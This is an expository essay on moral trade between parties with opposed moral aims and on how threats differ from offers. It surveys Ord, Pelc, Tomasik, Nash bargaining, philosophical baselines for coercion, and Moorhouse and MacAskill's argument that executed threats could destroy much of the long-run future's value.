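# Threats in bargaining between parties with opposed moral aims

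## Compromise between parties with different moral aims

In bargaining between parties with opposed moral aims, each side wants, on moral grounds, something that the other thinks worthless or wrong. Examples include campaigners for and against abortion, or people who think eating meat is a grave wrong and people who think it harmless. Such parties can fight, leave one another alone, or look for terms that both prefer. One party can also threaten the other by committing to do something the other thinks terrible unless the other makes a concession. The study of these threats draws on moral philosophy and on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It starts with the agreements the parties could reach without threats, because those agreements create the gains that a threatener can take or destroy.

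### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) introduced that term for exchanges that are possible because the parties' moral views differ. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to charities that fight global poverty. Paul does not think that animals matter morally, but he enjoys many vegetarian dishes and eats meat mostly because it is a bit more convenient. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and gives about $100 a year to fight it. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will raise her giving to 1 percent of her income. With a small sacrifice, Paul directs several hundred dollars a year to a cause he cares about deeply, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

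In Ord's first example, each party is nearly indifferent to what the other asks for. His second example shows that people can trade even when they want exactly opposite things on an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and her coworker Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. An onlooker points out that the two donations will cancel out. Both also think well of Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000. Both can still prefer the deal if they disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each believes that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then sees the two opposed donations as equivalent to $500 for their own side, and prefers the deal as long as a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side's campaign.

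The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc defines moral trade more narrowly than Ord in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (draft, January 2025). If a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days, Pelc considers this an ordinary trade, because neither minds what the other does on those days. In a moral trade, each party cares how the other behaves, so each can gain from a change in the other's conduct and can also be hurt by that conduct.

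In Pelc's model of the donation swap, two partisans have $100 each. Each values a dollar to their own party at *g*, a dollar to the other party at −*g*, and a dollar to a shared cause at *c*. If both give to their parties, the effects cancel and each gets 0. If both give to the shared cause instead, each gets 200*c*. But a partisan who secretly funds their party while the other keeps the agreement gets 100*g* + 100*c*, which is more than 200*c* whenever *g* exceeds *c*. Good intentions may therefore not be enough, and the agreement needs trust or a penalty for breaking it, such as the money in escrow that Ord suggests.

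Most people surveyed said they would accept such deals. In Pelc's first survey, of 2,244 Americans, 86.2% said they would take the deal on party donations and 73% said the same of a deal between supporters and opponents of abortion rights. A second survey asked 2,139 Democrats and Republicans about the party version in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, and just over 83% agreed to it (78% of strong partisans, 88% of moderates). The donations were hypothetical, so these figures are better evidence of whether people object morally to trading than of what they would do with their own money. Of the specific worries listed in the first survey, respondents most often chose distrust of the other person's word. The one serious attempt at a market for such swaps, a website called Repledge, aimed to match donations in the 2012 presidential election but closed before it had matched any.

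### Compromise instead of a contest

Parties who would otherwise fight for control can also gain from compromise. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) imagines two factions, deep ecologists and animal welfarists, racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. He assumes that the winner could impose its values on the whole future. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while the animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wildlife habitats disappear. Each faction values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 50 to each.

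But the ecologists do not value everything in an ecosystem equally. They may care more about the diversity of species than the number of organisms, and more about large animals than termites. The welfarists could therefore offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side then gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50. The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the assumption that each side can meet the other's strongest concerns while giving up little that it values itself.

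Economists call a change like this, which makes at least one party better off and none worse off, a *Pareto improvement*. The *gains from trade* are how much better each party does, judged by its own values, with an agreement than without one. In Tomasik's example, each faction gains 10.

Measuring the gains from a deal requires knowing the *disagreement point*, which is the outcome if the parties reach no agreement. For Victoria and Paul it is life as before, and for Tomasik's factions it is the race. The *isolation outcome* is what each party would have if the two never interacted. It can differ from the disagreement point. For example, neighbouring states that fail to agree may go to war, and both may then do worse than if they had never interacted.

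Sometimes the parties can find a Pareto improvement only by considering more options. Ord describes two people who spend a Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects. They would achieve more together, but each slightly prefers working alone on their own project to helping with the other's. Both may prefer to toss a coin to decide which project they work on together. They may also both prefer a side payment, where they work together on one person's project and that person moves some donations to a charity the other prefers.

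### How the parties divide the gains

There is usually more than one agreement that both sides prefer to none, and they will rank those agreements differently. John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed the rule that most later work takes as its starting point. The economist Alvin Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, states the set-up compactly. There is a set of pairs of payoffs that the parties can reach by some agreement, and there is one further pair that they receive if they do not agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the reachable pair that maximises

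(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two parties' payoffs under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point. In words, the rule maximises the product of the two gains.

Nash derived this formula from four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. The settlement should leave no Pareto improvement available, and it should treat the parties alike if their situations are alike. It should not depend on the units used for either party's payoffs, and it should not change if an option the parties would not have picked is removed. Roth showed that replacing the first condition with individual rationality, the requirement that both parties gain from the agreement, gives the same result.

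Tomasik works through a case with unequal power, in which the deep ecologists have an 80% chance of winning the race and the animal welfarists have a 20% chance. The disagreement point is therefore 80 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists. He uses an illustrative curve for the best achievable outcomes: if the welfarists get *w*, the ecologists get 100 − *w*²/100. An agreement that gives the welfarists 26 gives the ecologists about 93, and the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point is about 79. If the welfarists get 40, the ecologists get 84 and the product is 80. The product peaks when the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88, which are gains of about 14 and 8. The ecologists gain less from the deal but end up with far more because their disagreement point was much better.

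The rest of the discussion uses a simpler case, in which Alice and Bob have different moral aims and each control 5 units of resources. Each values resources linearly, so a tenth unit is worth as much to them as the first, and they can transfer units to each other. If they act alone, what one does with their 5 units neither helps nor harms the other. If they cooperate, the total is worth 12 instead of 10. This could happen, for instance, if 2 of the 10 units can go to something they both value in full, since each would then count those 2 units along with their share of the remaining 8.

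If isolation is the disagreement point, then d₁ = d₂ = 5. If Alice gets *a*, Bob gets 12 − *a*, and the product to maximise is (*a* − 5)(7 − *a*). The product is 0 when Alice gets 5 or 7, 0.75 when she gets 5.5 or 6.5, and largest, at 1, when she gets 6, so each party receives 6 and gains 1. More generally, as *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains, Nash's rule maximises the surplus and splits it equally when both parties value some resource linearly and have enough of it to compensate each other for any concession.

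The 6–6 split depends on the 5–5 starting point. In the simple case that Nash treated in 1950, neither party can affect how the other fares without the other's consent, which rules out threats. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) dropped this restriction, so threats could change the disagreement point and therefore the division.

### What transferable units assume

The total of 12 measures resources, not moral value. When Alice hands Bob a unit, her payoff falls by 1 on her scale and his rises by 1 on his. The example does not imply that, from a neutral standpoint, a unit does as much good in Bob's hands as in Alice's. Applying Nash's rule does not require that comparison either, because multiplying all of Bob's payoffs by ten, including his payoff at the disagreement point, makes every product ten times as large and leaves the same agreement with the largest product.

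Ord doubts that anyone could sensibly add up gains across moral views. If trade made the outcome 10% better on every view, one could at least report that percentage. If the percentages differed, there would be no clear way to weight them, and under many moral theories the difference can't be quantified at all. The example can therefore show that Alice loses a unit which Bob gains, or that both lose, but not that a loss to one outweighs a gain to the other.

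The assumption that units can be transferred freely, one for one, is also stronger than it looks. In Tomasik's example the best outcomes lie along a curve, so a unit that the welfarists give up may bring the ecologists more or less than one unit. People may also refuse some kinds of trade. Tomasik notes that offering people money for something they hold sacred seems to make them less willing to compromise, though they are more willing to trade one sacred value for another. Alice and Bob have no such objections, which simplifies the arithmetic and makes them more accommodating than many real opponents.

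### When the gains are large and when they are small

The size of the surplus depends on how much the parties' aims conflict. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how well the long-run future might go, gives several reasons to expect large gains. The parties may want different resources, or want them in different places or at different times, or they may accept different levels of risk. Suppose most people want a good future by common-sense standards, while a minority of total utilitarians wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Each group would then have a future it considers nearly ideal, as long as neither used threats to take more.

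Even parties who want the same resources can both do well if one use of those resources serves both views. Forethought's example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which might satisfy people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom. In Tomasik's example, one party wants to maximize the number of paperclips, another wants to maximize the number of staples, and staples can be designed with room for a paperclip inside.

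Without such a design, the paperclip and staple parties have little to gain from compromise. If each values its product linearly and is neutral about risk, a guaranteed two-thirds of all resources is worth as much as a two-thirds chance of getting everything, so compromise saves them only what they would lose by fighting. With diminishing returns, where the first resources matter most, a guaranteed share is worth more than a proportional chance of getting everything. Increasing returns have the opposite effect. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of an amount of matter *M* is worth *M*²/4 to this person, and an even chance of all of it is worth *M*²/2, so they would rather fight.

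Similar views can leave less room for a deal than dissimilar ones. Two people who both prize worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, since no act of worship serves both gods. Similarly, Pelc argues that when every political issue splits along the same party line, opponents have trouble finding a cause, such as Oxfam, on which they are not opposed.

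Forethought expects gains to be especially small between parties who value resources linearly, do not discount the future, and have different and very specific ideas of the best use of everything. It also suggests that such views may become more common as people grow richer, because people stop bargaining over easily satisfied wants once they have met them. Alice and Bob value resources linearly, so their surplus of 2 depends on the overlap in what they want. Without that overlap, the total would stay at 10, each would keep 5, and there would be no gains to divide.

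The prospect of trade can also change what people do beforehand. Ord notes that a person with no moral concern for animals could start eating meat just to get something in return for giving it up. He accepts that such incentives could cancel a significant part of the gains in some areas, but he sees little danger of them making things worse overall, since people who believed their offers did harm would stop making them. That reply works only if the people making the offers can tell what effect they have. Ord himself says that it is hard for Victoria to know whether Paul would have given up meat anyway, and that Paul may not know either.

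## What separates a threat from an offer

Two people each tell a vegetarian, "Pay me and I will stop eating meat." The first has eaten meat all his life because he likes it. The second dislikes it and started eating it last month, after hearing that vegetarians pay people to stop. The first seems to be making an offer, while the second's proposal is closer to a threat. A party that wants to accept offers but refuse threats needs a way to tell them apart.

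### Threats, warnings, promises and offers

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defined a threat by the preferences of the person who makes it. That person says he will do something if the other party does not comply, although he would rather not do it when the time comes. If he would want to do it anyway, he is only giving a warning. Because he would be reluctant to act, a threat needs a *commitment*, a binding and visible restriction on his own later choices. A promise is a commitment to do something the other party wants if it complies. The maker bears the burden of carrying out a promise when it succeeds and a threat when it fails.

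Most philosophers have started instead from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises his account, one person coerces another when he credibly claims that he will make some action less attractive to her than refraining from it, and she refrains at least partly to avoid what he announced. Coercion in this sense requires success, but a threat the target refuses is still a threat. Refused threats matter in bargaining because the threatener may carry them out.

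Nozick separated threats from warnings by the speaker's reasons. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on his essay, describes an employer who announces that he will close the business if the workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open, and commits to closing only to sway the vote, he is making a threat. If he would prefer to close and says so just to inform the workers, he is giving a warning. Philosophers dispute the case where he would close anyway but announces it in the hope of changing the vote. In a similar case, Nozick thought that a teacher who tells a lazy student that he will fail is giving a warning. The teacher would fail the student anyway, and only the announcement is meant to change what the student does.

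This is a useful place to draw the line in bargaining. If the workers had a firm reputation for ignoring such announcements, an employer who wanted to stay open would gain nothing by committing to close, while one who wanted to close would do so anyway. There may also be a moral difference. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrong than a deliberately false warning about harm from another source, and wrong in a different way.

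Offers are hard to separate from threats because they have the same form. In both, the proposer says he will do one thing if the recipient agrees and another if she does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to classify such proposals by comparing the result the recipient likes less with a *baseline* situation. The proposal is a threat if that result is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it is not. For a robber's victim, the result she likes less is keeping her money and being hurt. Normally she could keep her money unharmed, so the robber is making a threat. For a customer being sold a holiday, it is getting no holiday. People do not normally get free holidays, so the salesman is making an offer.

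Some proposals combine a reward with a penalty. Suppose Rebecca, the gun rights supporter in Ord's donation swap, tells Christopher that she will give to Oxfam if he stops funding gun control, and will double her gift to the gun rights charity if he does not. The Oxfam donation would make him better off, but the doubled gift would leave him worse off than before, so by this method her proposal is a threat. "Worse off" here means worse by Christopher's own values. In moral bargaining, the harm often falls on someone else, such as an animal, and the recipient of the proposal is worse off because she cares about the victim.

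### The normal course of events

Nozick took the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* distinguishes two readings of this phrase: a statistical baseline, what one would usually expect to happen, and a moral baseline, what ought to happen. In the robber's case the two baselines are the same, since people normally keep their money and go unharmed, and this is also what ought to happen.

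In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner beats a man every morning, whatever the man does. One day the owner says that he will skip the next beating if the man performs some task. This is an improvement on what normally happens, so by that standard the proposal would be an offer. Yet almost anyone would say that the man acts under threat of a beating.

The statistical baseline can also be wrong in the other direction. The handout on Nozick gives the example of a shop that has sold bread at the same price for a year and then raises it sharply. Customers are worse off than they had come to expect, but the shopkeeper has only made them a worse offer.

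For moral bargaining, the most serious problem is that a patient threatener can change what is normal. If someone starts eating meat in January and in February asks for money to stop, he has departed from his usual habits, so his proposal looks like a threat. If he waits three years before asking, eating meat is his usual habit, and the same scheme looks like an offer.

### What ought to happen

The legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer developed the most prominent moral version in *Coercion* (1987). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his test has two parts. A proposal is a threat if, when the recipient refuses, the proposer will make her worse off than she ought to be. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepts that other questions may call for other baselines. But he holds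 that one needs a moral baseline to decide when coercion is wrong or reduces the victim's responsibility.

This gives the right answer about the slave owner, because nobody ought to be beating the man. It is much less helpful when the parties disagree about what ought to happen. Victoria, the vegetarian in Ord's first example, thinks Paul should give up meat without getting anything in return. If he asks for something, then by her morality he is threatening to go on doing wrong. Paul might think Victoria owes the poor more than the $100 a year she gives, and could then say she is threatening to keep giving too little unless he changes his diet. Each could accuse the other of making a threat, even though both welcome the trade.

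When the statistical and moral baselines diverge, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. By Victoria's morality, this makes Paul's proposal a threat. Michael Gorr goes further and lets the recipient's preferences decide every case. He accepts that if Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching, Smith coerces Jones by offering to change his habits for a fee. On that view, much moral trade would be coercive.

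Wertheimer's version also has a gap. It often depends on whether the proposer would violate the recipient's rights, but someone who commits to torturing animals unless Victoria pays him would not obviously violate any right of hers. To count his proposal as a threat, the test has to include wrongs done to others. The parties then have to agree on who else can be wronged, which may be the very thing they dispute.

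Kiener reports the further objection that moral definitions of coercion are circular. If we have to know that a proposal is wrong before we can call it coercive, we can't explain why it is wrong by calling it coercive. Critics also point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone, even if the officer has every right to.

### What would have happened had the parties never met

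One can avoid the moral question by comparing the proposal with what would happen if the proposer were absent. A second handout, also titled *Coercion* (2026), describes a version of this approach that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called the "subtraction baseline". He rejected Nozick's baseline partly because of cases like the shopkeeper's. David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) develops a related idea with the example of an employer who offers a destitute person on an island work at a wage that barely keeps her alive. If the employer has stopped her from building a boat to the mainland, Zimmerman compares the wage with what she could have had there and concludes that the offer is coercive.

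In bargaining theory, the corresponding baseline is the isolation outcome. The disagreement point cannot be the baseline, because it includes any cruelty a person has committed to if there is no deal. His proposal to refrain for a fee would then improve on the baseline, and every credible threat would count as an offer.

The never-met baseline gives the right answer about the slave owner, since without him the man would not be facing a daily beating, but an uncomfortable one about rescue. A passer-by finds someone drowning and demands an enormous fee for an easy and safe rescue. Had they never met, the person would have drowned, so the demand is an offer. Other baselines do not settle the matter much better. The answer depends on whether people usually rescue strangers under the statistical baseline, and on whether the passer-by has a duty to rescue under the moral baseline. One can still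 criticise the passer-by for exploitation, which is taking unfair advantage of someone's situation, without calling his demand a threat.

The never-met baseline also needs revising. Suppose the newcomer took up meat in the hope that some vegetarian would pay him to stop. Had he never met Victoria, he would still be eating meat and waiting for someone else to pay him. Taken literally, the baseline therefore makes his proposal to her an offer. To classify it correctly as a threat, we have to remove both his meeting with Victoria and his hope of being paid by anyone.

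### Four proposals from moral bargaining

The table compares the baselines on four proposals. The last column includes the repair.

| Proposal | What normally happens | What ought to happen | Had they never met, with no hope of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| He eats meat anyway and asks for money to stop | Offer | Threat by the vegetarian's morality, offer by his | Offer |
| He starts eating meat in order to collect a payment | Threat at first, offer once it is a habit | Threat by the vegetarian's morality, offer by his | Threat |
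| He will withdraw a donation unless the other party drops a rival cause | Threat, if he gives regularly | Depends on whether he has a duty to give | Threat, if he would have given anyway |
| He commits to cruelty he has no other reason for | Threat, unless he is cruel routinely | Threat, except on a view that gives the victims no weight | Threat |

The moral baseline gives the same answer for both meat eaters, since Victoria thinks both do wrong and Paul thinks neither does. But the two meat eaters differ in a way that should matter to Victoria whatever she thinks of meat. If nobody paid for such promises, the lifelong meat eater would still eat meat, and the newcomer would never have started.

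The donation case is the least clear. Suppose Christopher gives $1,000 a year to Oxfam, which Rebecca also values, and says he will stop unless she drops her support for gun rights. If he would have given the money without ever knowing her, he is threatening to take away something she would otherwise have had. If he began giving only because she persuaded him, stopping would put her back where she would have been without him, so he is offering to continue. Calling this an offer seems too lenient, though, if he now cares about Oxfam for its own sake and would stop only to put pressure on her. If he instead wants the $1,000 to campaign against her side, and intends to move it whether or not the news changes her mind, he is giving a warning.

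### Why paying people to stop can lead others to start

Economists met the same problem in a debate about nuisances. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that if legal rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the most valuable use of their resources, whoever holds the rights. His example was a rancher whose cattle damage a neighbouring farmer's crops. Suppose the herd earns the rancher $300 a year and does $500 of damage. If the rancher has the right to keep the herd, the farmer can pay him $400 to give it up, and both are $100 better off than if he kept it.

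Now suppose another neighbour has the same right but would lose $100 a year by keeping cattle, so he would never buy any if the farmer weren't there. If he can commit to keeping a herd unless the farmer pays him, he too can ask for $400. George Mumey in 1971, and George Daly and Fred Giertz in 1975, asked whether Coase's kind of bargaining invites such extortion.

If the farmer pays, no cattle arrive and the land is used as it would have been anyway, so Coase's conclusion about the use of resources still holds. But the farmer has lost $400 for nothing, and the neighbour may have spent money to make his plan believable. If the farmer refuses and the neighbour goes ahead, together they lose $600 a year. Coase later objected in "Blackmail", a 1987 lecture printed the following year, that blackmailers spend resources collecting information that they then suppress in return for payment.

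Similar incentives can arise in moral trade. Imagine a fund that has $20,000 and pays people $200 a year to give up meat. At first 100 people in a town eat meat. All of them would stop for that sum, and the fund can pay them all. Then 50 vegetarians hear about it and start eating meat to qualify. The fund cannot tell who they are, so it picks 100 of the 150 at random. On average it pays about 67 of the original meat eaters and 33 of the newcomers. If the 50 people it doesn't pay keep eating meat, the fund has achieved half the reduction it expected.

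A vegetarian has a financial reason to start eating meat whenever the chance of payment multiplied by the amount exceeds the cost of qualifying. Here the chance is two-thirds, so starting is worth about $133. Someone who would need $60 to accept a qualifying year of eating meat would still come out ahead on average. The fund does some good on these numbers, which fits Ord's expectation that such incentives would reduce the gains from moral trade more often than reverse them.

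This problem can arise even if the activity never starts. One of Pelc's examples of moral trade is the Amazon Fund, through which Norway and other wealthy countries compensate Brazilian farmers who could gain by turning rainforest into farmland. Paying a farmer who was about to clear his land saves forest, but the payments also give farmers with no such plans a reason to claim they have them.

### Trust about what would have happened

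Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust in moral trade, one of which is *factual trust*, or trust that each party is doing what it agreed to do. If Victoria agrees to donate 1 percent of her income and Paul agrees not to eat meat in return, each needs to know that the other is complying. They can check, for instance by looking at donation receipts at the end of the tax year, and call off the deal if either has cheated. Regular checks give both a reason to keep their word so that the deal can continue.

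*Counterfactual trust* concerns what each party would have done without the deal. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul has to believe that she would not have given the extra money anyway. Ordinary shoppers seldom face this problem, because a greengrocer is very unlikely to give vegetables away. Ord thinks it is a serious obstacle in moral trade, and one that contract law seems unable to remove. A court can find out whether someone made a donation, but it has no record of what that person would otherwise have done. Long agreements make the problem worse, because it is harder to predict what anyone would be doing in ten years.

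Ord is mainly concerned that someone might sell a change that was going to happen anyway. A similar problem arises if someone starts eating meat in order to be paid to stop. To detect this, we would need to know whether he would have eaten meat if nobody paid people to stop. Checking that he keeps his promise would not tell us, because he could keep it exactly and still have extorted the payment.

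### A test for parties who reject each other's morality

Of the three baselines, opponents could most plausibly agree to use the never-met baseline, provided it also excludes anything done in the hope of payment. Victoria and Paul can agree on whether Paul ate meat before he heard of moral trade, even if they never agree on whether animals matter. The moral baseline would require them to settle that dispute before they could classify any proposal. The statistical baseline requires no moral agreement, but people can gain under it by beginning their threats early.

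Asking whether the proposer would have done the thing anyway isn't enough to separate a threat from an offer. The slave owner would have, so his statement is closer to a warning on Schelling's definition. That definition helps identify who needs a commitment to be believed, but it doesn't account for how the owner came to have power over the man. The never-met baseline compares the man's situation under the proposal with one in which the owner has no power over him.

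Using the baseline means accepting some unwelcome conclusions. Victoria would have to treat a lifelong meat eater's request for money to stop as an offer, even if she believes he has been doing something terrible for decades. She could still disapprove of him, or refuse because the offer is too expensive. But her payment would buy a real change, which it would not if he had started eating meat so that she would pay him to stop.

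Evidence about what someone would have done is often weak. The best evidence is how he acted before anyone could expect payment. Whether he does the thing in private, and whether he enjoys it or makes a sacrifice to do it, are also useful evidence. Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest over short periods, such as a year, and between friends or people of known moral character. He also notes that Victoria could find it harder to trust Paul's account of himself if people knew that Paul was interested in moral trade and such trades often concerned vegetarianism.

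Motives can also be mixed. Suppose someone who used to eat meat twice a week now eats it every day, hoping for a larger payment for giving it up. Their proposal to stop is an offer about the original two days and a threat about the other five. If the parties can't establish such facts, they may do better to agree on a baseline, such as each side's conduct in some year before the bargaining began.

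## The argument that threats can erase the gains from moral trade

A party may learn to tell threats from offers and still have no way to stop others from making threats. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that threats could destroy most of the value of a future built on trade and compromise. They add that such a future could even turn out "worse than extinction".

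In their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how humanity could reach a very good long-run future if only a minority of people come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. They think the most likely way is for that minority to trade with everyone else. They do not claim to know which view is correct, but take one type of view at a time and ask how good the future would be by its standard. In a summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill names threats as one of three big challenges to this hope. The other two are small gains from trade between parties who value resources linearly and obstacles such as a few people seizing most of the power.

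### From moral difference to executed threats

Moral trade is possible because an act can matter a great deal on one moral view and hardly at all on another. The argument about threats starts from the same fact. Paul can give up meat with little sacrifice, but he could also mistreat animals without feeling that he had done wrong. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she would use for things he doesn't value at all.

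Parties to an ordinary moral trade can agree that whatever made their agreement binding did not make the world worse. But Bob will probably think the world is worse whether or not he pays Alice. If he pays, she spends his resources on things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. He would prefer never to have met her, so her proposal is a threat by the never-met baseline.

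Alice also has to be able to commit to her threat, because once Bob has refused, she would rather save the money and effort that cruelty takes. MacAskill's summary mentions two ways to do this. A group could make a binding commitment, or it could "self-modify", changing its own motives so that it would want to carry out the threat. Both are hard for people today, but the essay is about a future with AI systems far more capable than humans, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such systems could make "iron-clad contracts" possible.

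They say these contracts help trade, because parties who cannot break their word do not need to trust each other. Pelc's two partisans, for example, could no longer cheat on their donation swap. But contracts that can bind Paul to a vegetarian diet could presumably bind Alice to cruelty as well. Better enforcement would therefore increase both the gains from trade and the danger from threats, unless the enforcer could recognise threats and refuse to enforce them.

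If Bob always gave in, he would lose resources but the animals would come to no harm. The next premise is that parties sometimes carry out their threats, for instance because Alice has misjudged what Bob will put up with. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume this without explaining how it would happen.

Their last premise is that bad things may count for more than good things, or take fewer resources to produce. On a negative-leaning view, preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. On some other views, there is a limit to how good the world can be but no limit to how bad it can be. And even if a unit of suffering weighs exactly as much as a unit of happiness, the same resources may be able to produce far more suffering than happiness.

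Some parts of the argument need only some of these premises. Moral difference and commitment are enough for Alice to extort resources from Bob. If threateners also carry out some threats, they cause real harm. If they devote a large share of all resources to carrying out threats, most of the future's value could be lost even if goods and bads weigh the same. Under the last premise, a small share could do the same damage.

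### Why impartial concern raises leverage

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, a page on a website about risks of suffering on a vast scale, gives an example of a threat. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can spend $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 from him not to press it. Her *leverage* is the harm she can do, as Bob values it, divided by what it costs her, so here it is $10,000 / $500, or 20. If Bob believes her, he expects to have $9,000 left if he pays and nothing if he refuses.

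Alice can't do more than $10,000 of damage in this example, because Bob has nothing else to lose. He could also protect the money by putting it in a vault, insuring it, or moving it out of the button's reach. Each of these reduces what Alice can destroy or raises what she has to spend.

Now suppose that Bob cares impartially about animals, giving their suffering the same weight wherever it happens and whoever causes it. He can't put every animal in a vault. Even if he could protect all those now alive, Alice could breed more on her own land and mistreat them there. If each dollar she spends on cruelty does harm that he would pay $20 to prevent, her $10,000 could do $200,000 worth of harm by his values, which is 20 times his wealth.

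The most she can extort is still the $10,000 that Bob owns, but the damage from carrying out a threat has no such limit. A threat that fails can therefore do far more damage than it could have earned her.

Views that value resources linearly are especially vulnerable to threats. On such views, according to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, each parcel of resources adds to or subtracts from the total independently of the others, wherever and whenever it exists. A cruel act in a distant galaxy counts as much as one next door, and the millionth counts as much as the first. But someone who cares only about the animals in his own village might be able to guard them. Someone who believes only that he himself must not be cruel gives Alice no leverage, since her cruelty would not break his rule.

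Threats can also take less effort when many people share an impartial concern. If a thousand people care about the same animals, Alice can make her demand to all of them and would need to carry out the cruelty only once, while robbing a thousand owners would take a thousand break-ins. But each of the thousand may hope that someone else will meet her demand, which makes it more likely that nobody will.

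Alice could instead threaten to withhold something good. In a note in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider threats to destroy what Bob values, or to stop producing it. They worry about these less than threats to cause harm, because causing harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources. Suppose Alice was going to give a unit of resources to Oxfam, which Bob also values. If she keeps it, he loses one unit of good. If she gives it as planned but spends another unit on cruelty that he counts as nine units of harm, he loses nine. They add that the law today offers far less protection against threats to withhold large amounts of good.

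### Extortion, execution and avoidance

Threats can reduce what the parties get from trade in several ways. In the earlier bargaining example, Alice and Bob have 5 units each if they act alone and 6 each if they cooperate. Suppose that each unit Alice spends on cruelty does harm that Bob counts as 9 units. Bob's payment in the table is only an illustration, since its size depends on how the threat changes the bargain.

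| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| They cooperate without threats | 6 | 6 |
| They cooperate, but Bob gives in to a threat and hands over 2 units | 8 | 4 |
| Bob refuses, and Alice spends half a unit on cruelty | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob avoids all contact with Alice | 5 | 5 |

When Bob gives in to Alice's threat, he is worse off than if he had never met her, although they still produce everything that cooperation allows. Whether the world is worse depends on whose values are better. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others. If so, threats would tend to move resources away from their best uses, and those people could lose most of what they have even if nobody carries out a threat.

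When Alice carries out the threat, both do worse than they would have alone. She has wasted half a unit, and Bob subtracts 4.5 units of harm from the 5 units he kept. This is the only row in which both end up with less than 5.

Avoiding threats means giving up some or all of the gains from cooperation. Bob could refuse contact, as in the last row, or he could cooperate with Alice and spend some of his 6 units on defence. Guards and weapons produce nothing he values, so spending even one unit on them would leave him no better off than he would have been alone.

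The target of a threat could also hide what he cares about. Tobias Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a threat depends on what the threatener believes the target values, so misrepresenting one's values might be a defence. The threatener may see through the pretence, though. Hiding one's values also makes trade harder. Victoria cannot offer to give more to charity if Paul becomes a vegetarian without revealing that she cares about animals.

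Powerful parties might avoid threats by giving up some of their independence. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Moorhouse suggests that rivals such as the United States and China could agree to share future power while neither knows which of them would come out ahead. He expects such deals to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power. A commenter, OscarD, replies that two separate powers could still threaten or fight each other. He would prefer them to build a single AI system together, with each having some influence over it, because he thinks moral trade is easier within one agent than between two. However, neither power could then act alone, even on matters where it did not want to compromise.

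These losses are easy to overlook. If no threat was ever carried out, that may be because nobody made any, because the targets always gave in, or because people with different values learned to avoid each other.

### How small a share is enough

The damage from executed threats depends on how many resources go into them and how much harm each unit does. Let *f* be the fraction of all resources that threateners use to carry out threats. Suppose that every other unit does one unit of good, and that each unit used for threats does *r* units of harm. With total resources set at 1, the value of the outcome is

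(1 − *f*) − *rf* = 1 − (1 + *r*)*f*.

Each unit that goes into a threat reduces the total by 1 + *r*, because it does *r* units of harm instead of one unit of good. The outcome has positive value only if *f* is below 1/(1 + *r*).

| Harm per unit (*r*) | Value lost if *f* is 1% | Share that halves the value | Share that erases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 25% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 99 | 100% | 0.5% | 1% |

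Forethought says in a note that if goods and bads weigh equally, using 1% of resources for the worst possible threats reduces the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the same 1% makes the future worse than nothing.

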